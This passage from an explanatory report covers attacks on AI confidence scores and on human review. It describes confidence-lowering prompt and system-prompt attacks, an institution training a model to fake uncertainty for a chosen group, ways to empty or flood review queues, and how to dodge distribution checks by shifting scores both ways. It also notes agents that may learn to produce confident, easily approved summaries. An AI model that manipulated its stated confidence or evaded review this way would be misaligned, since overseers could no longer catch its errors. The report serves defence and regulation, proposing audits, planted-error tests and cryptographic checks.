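The attack also changed the answer on 42% of the questions that the main models had originally answered correctly. For GPT-4o, the figure was 13%. So this was not purely a calibration attack, and an accuracy check might have caught it.

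A second attack added a string of words to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's question. It lowered average confidence by 10.3 points across all the tests of Llama-3-8B, and by 29.5 points in one of them, but by only 1.6 points in GPT-3.5. This kind of attack could do lasting damage because one change to the system prompt affects every question that follows.

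In another test, the researchers removed words from the questions one at a time. Average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even when most of a question was missing. A confidence score that stays nearly as high when the model has so little of the question to work from gives an overseer little information to begin with.

By contrast, stated confidence shifted a great deal when the researchers added phrases explicitly telling the model to change how confident it was. An attacker who can insert such a phrase into the prompt may not need a more sophisticated method.

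The defences performed poorly. Rephrasing the prompt changed the model's confidence even when there was no attack, by as much as 25 points on average in one test. Filters designed to catch suspicious text missed most of the attacked prompts in most tests.

Obadinma and Zhu only tried to lower confidence, arguing that the models were already so confident that there was little room to raise it. But a small increase could still do harm if it moved the few doubtful answers above a review threshold. It is unclear how easily an attacker could do this to current models.

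### Institutions that fake uncertainty

The attacker may also be the organisation that runs the model. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that uses human review, normally a safeguard, to turn away a particular group without openly refusing them. The lender trains its model to report low confidence for these applicants and sends them into a long review with demanding requirements, so that many give up. Regulators see few refusals, and the lender can say that it was being careful.

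The researchers retrained ordinary models to give low confidence for a chosen group while still ranking the right answer first.

| Prediction and targeted group | Accuracy for the group, before and after | Overall calibration error, before and after | Calibration error at the targeted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment: under 35, credit score below 600, seeking a home-improvement loan | 93.6%, 93.7% | 0.9, 2.9 | 11.4 |
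| Income above $50,000: married people in professional jobs | 76.3%, 76.3% | 1.1, 2.3 | 9.2 |
| Age from a photograph: white men | 61.7%, 61.8% | 6.7, 17.3 | 32.9 |

The loan applicants in the first row made up about 2% of the total. The retrained model was designed to give them about 60% confidence, although its predictions were correct for almost 94% of them. An accuracy audit would have found nothing, and an overall calibration error of 2.9 points could easily pass as ordinary imprecision. The problem was clearer in the range of scores that the lender had targeted.

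Rabanser and colleagues propose a check based on this pattern. An auditor supplies cases with known answers, and the institution runs its model on them. The institution then produces a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The proof lets the auditor confirm, without seeing the model, that it produced the scores and that calibration error in every range of scores is below an agreed limit.

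Proving that the scores came from the model would not be enough. The paper shows mathematically that someone can always build a network that changes the scores for a chosen group and leaves everything else alone. The auditor would then receive misleading scores that really did come from the model, so the check also has to test calibration.

The check's main weakness is that it needs enough people from the targeted group among the auditor's cases. In the researchers' tests, detection became less reliable as the cases included fewer members of that group. An auditor who doesn't know whom the institution might target could miss the group entirely. Failing the check doesn't prove dishonesty, since models are often poorly calibrated by accident.

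Computing time is another limit. The proof took about 0.4 seconds for each loan applicant, but an estimated 333 seconds for each photograph in the age task. At that rate, checking 1,000 photographs would take about 92 hours.

Outsiders may also want to create false doubt. Rabanser and colleagues cite research by Lorenz and colleagues (2023) in which attackers cause a system to hand over many more cases to humans than it should, which makes the system less useful or forces its operator to pay for more human work. Emde and colleagues describe a related attack on organisations that monitor a model's calibration and withdraw the model whenever it looks abnormal. An attacker can shut down the service by making the calibration look bad.

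### What an attack could do to human review

*Human-AI Complementarity*, the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, provides figures for estimating the harm. People decided the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, and the AI decided the other 1,638. Nobody attacked this system, so the following calculations show what a successful attack would do, not how easy it would be to carry out.

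| Attack | Sentences that people review | Wrong verdicts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 280 | About 205 | 89.3% |
| All doubtful sentences pushed above the threshold | 0 | About 236 | 87.7% |
| All sentences pushed below the threshold | 1,918 | About 372 | 80.6% |

In the first attack, nobody reviews the doubtful sentences. The AI gets about 111 of them wrong, while people would have got about 80 wrong, so the attack adds roughly 30 errors.

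The second attack sends everything to people, giving them nearly seven times as much work. Each sentence in the study received about 5.5 ratings, and people completed about 25 ratings an hour. Reviewing the 280 sentences would therefore take about 61 hours of work, and reviewing all 1,918 would take about 419 hours. Accuracy would also fall to 80.6%, because people were less accurate than the AI on the sentences it had been sure about. This assumes the reviewers have enough time. If they had only 61 hours, they would probably make more mistakes or leave most of the sentences unchecked.

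False doubt causes about 167 extra errors here, compared with about 30 for false certainty. It is also much easier to notice, because reviewers will complain when their workload multiplies.

These averages understate what a targeted attacker could do. Suppose one person reviews each of the 280 doubtful sentences, as accurately as the unassisted individuals in the study's second round. The reviewers would correct about 68 of the AI's 111 errors but overturn about 49 of its right verdicts, for a net gain of about 19. An attacker who hid all 280 sentences from the reviewers would therefore add about 19 errors. Hiding only the 111 wrong verdicts would add about 68, because it would prevent every correction but none of the reviewers' mistakes.

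A maximum miscalibration attack on the whole set would send people the 1,682 sentences that the AI had right and none of the 236 it had wrong, so all 236 errors would stand. Every correct verdict would have to come from people, so overall accuracy could not exceed 80.6%, the accuracy of people working alone.

Many attackers would want to get only one false claim past review. That would change accuracy by about 0.05 percentage points, which nobody would notice. The harm would depend on the claim, but average accuracy gives a false drug dose the same weight as a misspelt street name.

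### How people might respond to attacked scores

When an organisation shows confidence scores to overseers, an attack on those scores directly affects their judgment. No published experiment seems to have shown overseers the scores of a model under attack, so the likely effect has to be inferred from experiments in which researchers distorted the scores themselves. People in those experiments rarely noticed that scores were ten points too high or too low. Even with constant feedback, many never learned to use a reversed scale, which is what a maximum miscalibration attack produces.

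Obadinma and colleagues also use earlier research to infer the effect on people. They cite a study by Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) in which a few confidently wrong answers damaged people's trust and performance. They also cite Rechkemmer and Yin as evidence that people rely more on an AI with high confidence scores, though participants in that experiment did not reliably do so.

In these experiments, the researchers distorted the scores on every case or a large share of them, but a real attacker might change one score in a thousand. The overseer would have learned from the other 999 that the scores were reliable, and would have good reason to believe the false one. Feedback that helps people correct a consistent distortion can't prepare them for such a rare change.

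Some experiments come close to the missing test of how attacks on confidence scores affect people. *When AI Persuades* (2026) studies attacks that change an AI's explanation instead of its score. Participants see either a right answer with a valid explanation or a wrong answer with a supporting explanation in the same format, and the attack succeeds if they trust the wrong answer. *Position* (2025), a paper on human factors in attacks on AI-assisted decisions, cites a study of attacks meant to reduce people's trust and reliance, and another of people reading altered diagnostic images. An experiment on confidence attacks could use a similar design, showing everyone the same answers but altering the scores for half the participants.

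### Checks that do not depend on the score

An organisation can start by monitoring the distribution of its scores, which it can do without knowing the right answers. In the DeepMind study, about 15% of sentences scored below the threshold. If an attacker pushed all of those sentences above it, the review queue would be empty. The chance of 30 ordinary sentences in a row scoring above the threshold is less than 1%. The underconfidence attack on traffic signs would be just as obvious, because average confidence fell from 98% to 59%.

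But an attacker can avoid this check by moving scores in both directions. In the fact-checking example, they could raise the scores of the 111 wrong verdicts above the threshold and lower the scores of 111 right ones below it. The queue would still hold 280 sentences and the overall distribution could look the same, but the AI would have been right about every sentence that people reviewed. Only a check that compares some of the answers with the truth could reveal this.

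Random audits can catch false claims among high-confidence cases. Auditing 5% of the 1,638 high-confidence sentences would add about 82 reviews to the original 280, an increase of 29%. A single false claim would have only a 5% chance of being audited, but if someone needed to get 20 false claims through, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would be audited.

Audits are slower at revealing a general rise in errors. Without an attack, about 7.6% of the high-confidence verdicts in the DeepMind study were wrong. If an attacker gave all the doubtful sentences high confidence scores, the error rate would rise to about 12.3%. An organisation would need to audit about 290 sentences for an 80% chance of detecting the change with a conventional statistical test, slightly more than the 280 sentences people originally reviewed. Monitoring the distribution of confidence scores would reveal this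 attack almost immediately.

Auditors also have to be more reliable than the AI on the cases they check. The study's ordinary reviewers were less reliable than the AI on high-confidence sentences, so when they disagreed with it, the mistake was more likely to be theirs. An audit would therefore need better-trained fact-checkers or more time for each sentence.

A second model used as a check may share the first one's weaknesses. Obadinma and colleagues designed an underconfidence attack for one classifier, then tested the altered images on another with a different design. The second classifier's average confidence fell from 91.6% to 78.0%. Even with the two models' outputs averaged, average confidence fell from 92.0% to 70.8%.

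However, an attack that leaves one model's answers unchanged may change another's. When the researchers designed the attack with full knowledge of the first classifier, the pair's average confidence fell to 63.7% while its calibration error stayed below five points, so its accuracy must also have dropped, to less than 70%. Comparing the two models' answers instead of averaging their scores might therefore reveal an attack that doesn't affect the first model's accuracy.

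The best independent check uses information that the attacker has not tampered with, such as the original records that hotline staff in Allegheny County could open. A fact-checker who looks for evidence before seeing the AI's score has a similar advantage, unless the attacker has also planted the evidence. These checks take longer than reading a percentage, so an organisation may have to reserve them for randomly chosen cases and those where a mistake would do the most harm, whatever their scores.

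## What laws and regulators require of scores and overseers

Audits, independent records and well-trained reviewers cost money, so some organisations will adopt them only if a rule requires it. Three sets of rules deal with scores and the people who use them. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems. The EU's highest court ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that some scores count as decisions in themselves. US Food and Drug Administration guidance covers software that gives recommendations to clinicians.

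| Rule | Requires calibrated scores? | Requires tests with real users? | Requires protection from tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13–15 | Not explicitly | Not explicitly | Yes, against unauthorised outsiders |
| SCHUFA ruling | No | No | No |
| US guidance on independent review | No | Only "in some cases" | No |

### Accuracy and interpretation in the AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk category includes uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and some police work. It also includes AI in certain products that already need a safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

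The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a provider to tell deployers how accurate the system was in tests, which metrics it used and what could change that accuracy. Where applicable, the provider must also explain how to interpret the output. The article doesn't mention calibration or confidence scores, so a provider could truthfully declare that its system is right 90% of the time while the system displays "99%" beside every answer.

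A regulator could still object, because Article 13 also requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider might reply that its instructions warn about the inflated scores, but telling people that an AI was overconfident did not significantly improve their decisions in Li, Yang and colleagues' experiments with city photographs.

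The European Commission's *Article 15* could lead to a clearer standard. It calls on the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", which could include calibration.

### What the AI Act expects of overseers

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that this oversight is meant to deal in particular with risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on risk management, data and cybersecurity.

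According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

These duties concern what the overseer is able to do. The article does not explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch, although an authority might ask for this evidence before accepting that oversight is effective.

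The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias rests on the assumption that awareness helps, which the experiments give reason to doubt. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study knew how to interpret a missing AI rating but still seem to have misread it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal effects of naming this bias in the Act and conclude that effective safeguards will need more research on how people work with AI.

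Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes some uses of face recognition. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each checker would wrongly confirm 40% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm a false match 16% of the time. If the same resemblance misleads them both, the figure could be as high as 40%, in which case the second check would add nothing.

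EU or national lawmakers can also waive this rule for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider two checks disproportionate. The waiver could cover police searches like those that led to the wrongful arrests in the United States and Britain.

### Protection against manipulated scores

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their "use, outputs or performance". A displayed confidence score is arguably part of the output, so this general duty should cover calibration attacks.

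The article's list of specific threats fits calibration attacks less well. It describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model "make a mistake", but a calibration attack leaves the answer unchanged. The list is not exhaustive, so providers are not exempt from addressing these attacks, but it could encourage them to test only whether an attack changes the answer. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret the robustness and cybersecurity rules as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance. A provider that measures performance only by accuracy would still miss calibration attacks.

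The rule against outside interference also does not cover a lender that distorts its own scores, as in Rabanser and colleagues' example. Other laws, such as anti-discrimination laws, might apply, but an authority would first have to notice the distortion.

### When the AI Act's duties apply

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A model on the market before the relevant date generally does not have to meet the new requirements unless its design changes significantly.

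The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 13 to 15, but they did change some related rules. The Commission can limit these articles for AI in regulated products where product law already gives equivalent protection. Systems that meet certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will count as satisfying Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now help their staff understand AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. For high-risk systems, Article 26 goes further and requires deployers to ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support, as *EU AI Act human oversight* explains.

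### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments and supplies the results to lenders. A court in Wiesbaden asked whether producing such a score could fall under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It was unclear whether SCHUFA made a decision, since the lender decided whether to grant the loan.

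In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court noted that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. It was concerned that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in legal protection, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

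The ruling therefore extends Article 22 to companies that produce scores for others to use. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court interpreted the article as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected does not invoke it. The prohibition has exceptions, and the law firm Michalsons explains that the Court sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether one under German law applied.

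The ruling's test is how people use a score, whereas Article 14 concerns what they are able to do with it. An employee's formal power to reject the score may make little difference if the lender nearly always follows it. The test does not depend on the score's quality, so even a well-calibrated score can count as a decision if lenders always follow it.

It can also be hard to establish how strongly someone draws on a score. A high acceptance rate, like VioGén's, does not by itself prove strong reliance. Cases in which the score was known to be wrong, like those in Allegheny County, would be better evidence.

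The GDPR could still change. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and they were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Letting clinicians review a recommendation

In the United States, software that supports clinical decisions can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria set by Congress. It must not analyse medical images or certain kinds of signal. It must work with medical information, support a health professional's decisions, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

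The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these criteria in non-binding guidance reissued on 29 January 2026. To support independent review, the guidance recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software point out relevant unknowns about the patient, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected data. A similar warning about the false zeros might have helped the hotline staff in Allegheny County.

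This information would help a clinician notice that the software had used the wrong blood pressure or a guideline that did not fit the patient, but it would not necessarily reveal poor calibration. If software gives a patient a 20% risk of a heart attack when the true risk is 10%, the clinician cannot discover this by checking that patient's data. Someone has to compare predictions with outcomes across many patients. The FDA's recommendations for independent review do not ask for calibration figures, and they mention tests with users only as something developers may need "in some cases".

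Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the FDA's fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the recommendation. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against certain software that predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from information such as blood pressure and smoking. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis also remains one, according to the FDA's slides on the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

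The boundary is uncertain for less obviously urgent decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not explained when a decision becomes "time critical".

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticises the agency's reasoning about automation bias as controversial and based on a single source from 2004. The guidance does cite only one conference paper for its claim that time pressure increases the bias. Later experiments with dermatologists and radiologists did not test the effect of urgency, but they support the wider concern that clinicians follow wrong advice.

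The skin, chest X-ray and mammogram systems described earlier would fail the first criterion because they analyse medical images. The FDA would regulate them as devices, and this guidance does not set out what evidence their developers would need.

### Overseers who cannot catch errors

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that rules and products make people responsible for oversight without giving them the means to do it. They write about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. Companies tell users to "review" and "double-check" the results, but the tools to do so are "virtually absent". Governance rules list what overseers should be able to do but barely address whether they can realistically do it at each decision.

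An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's plan, approving its actions and foreseeing the consequences. Agents produce more text than users have time to read, and repeated requests for approval make users stop paying close attention. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a later step. A confidence score for the whole plan would not solve this problem.

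Mitchell and colleagues also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's point about fading skills to people who leave their work to an agent. The problem could get worse if developers treat a tired user's approvals as signs of success and train on them, because the agent may then learn to produce confident, simplified summaries that are easy to approve.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Experiments have repeatedly shown that people accept wrong advice, but Mitchell and colleagues' evidence of lasting decline includes developers' own accounts and early research on brain activity during essay writing. The training loop is a possible mechanism that they did not measure. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI is either largely conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks in controlled studies, so there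 is little evidence from ordinary work.

Mitchell and colleagues discuss who has to do the work of oversight. They don't discuss who is legally to blame when it fails, but the two are connected, because an organisation may hold the employee who approved a decision responsible for an error that nobody in their position could have caught. Once Article 26's duty to support overseers applies, it could make blaming the employee harder to justify.

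### Why keep human review

Mitchell and colleagues would keep human oversight. An agent can delete files or make payments that nobody can reverse, and developers cannot test every sequence of actions in advance, so someone needs to be able to intervene while the agent is working. People may also have information that the system lacks, as the Allegheny hotline staff did.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making AI systems do what people want. They reply that nobody has shown this will happen, and that training on users' preferences may not achieve it, because people often prefer fluent, agreeable answers that make them less sceptical. Agents also ask people to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way, rather than giving them results to judge as a search engine does. This weakens another objection, that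 people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines.

They partly accept a third objection, that better tools would solve the problem. But a clearer display cannot give a tired reviewer a break or remove a target that rewards fast approvals, so they also recommend rotating staff, having people regularly do the task without AI, and keeping reviewers separate from anyone who benefits from an approval. They also propose having people judge first, but this did not help in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound trial.

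An organisation can test whether human review works by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this method, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* also calls for measuring detection and the quality of interventions instead of just checking that an approval button exists. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 45% and 75%. A test of this size can reveal a reviewer who approves almost everything, but it can't detect a small decline in the catch rate.

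Such tests also have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge their performance. Reviewers might then learn to spot planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.
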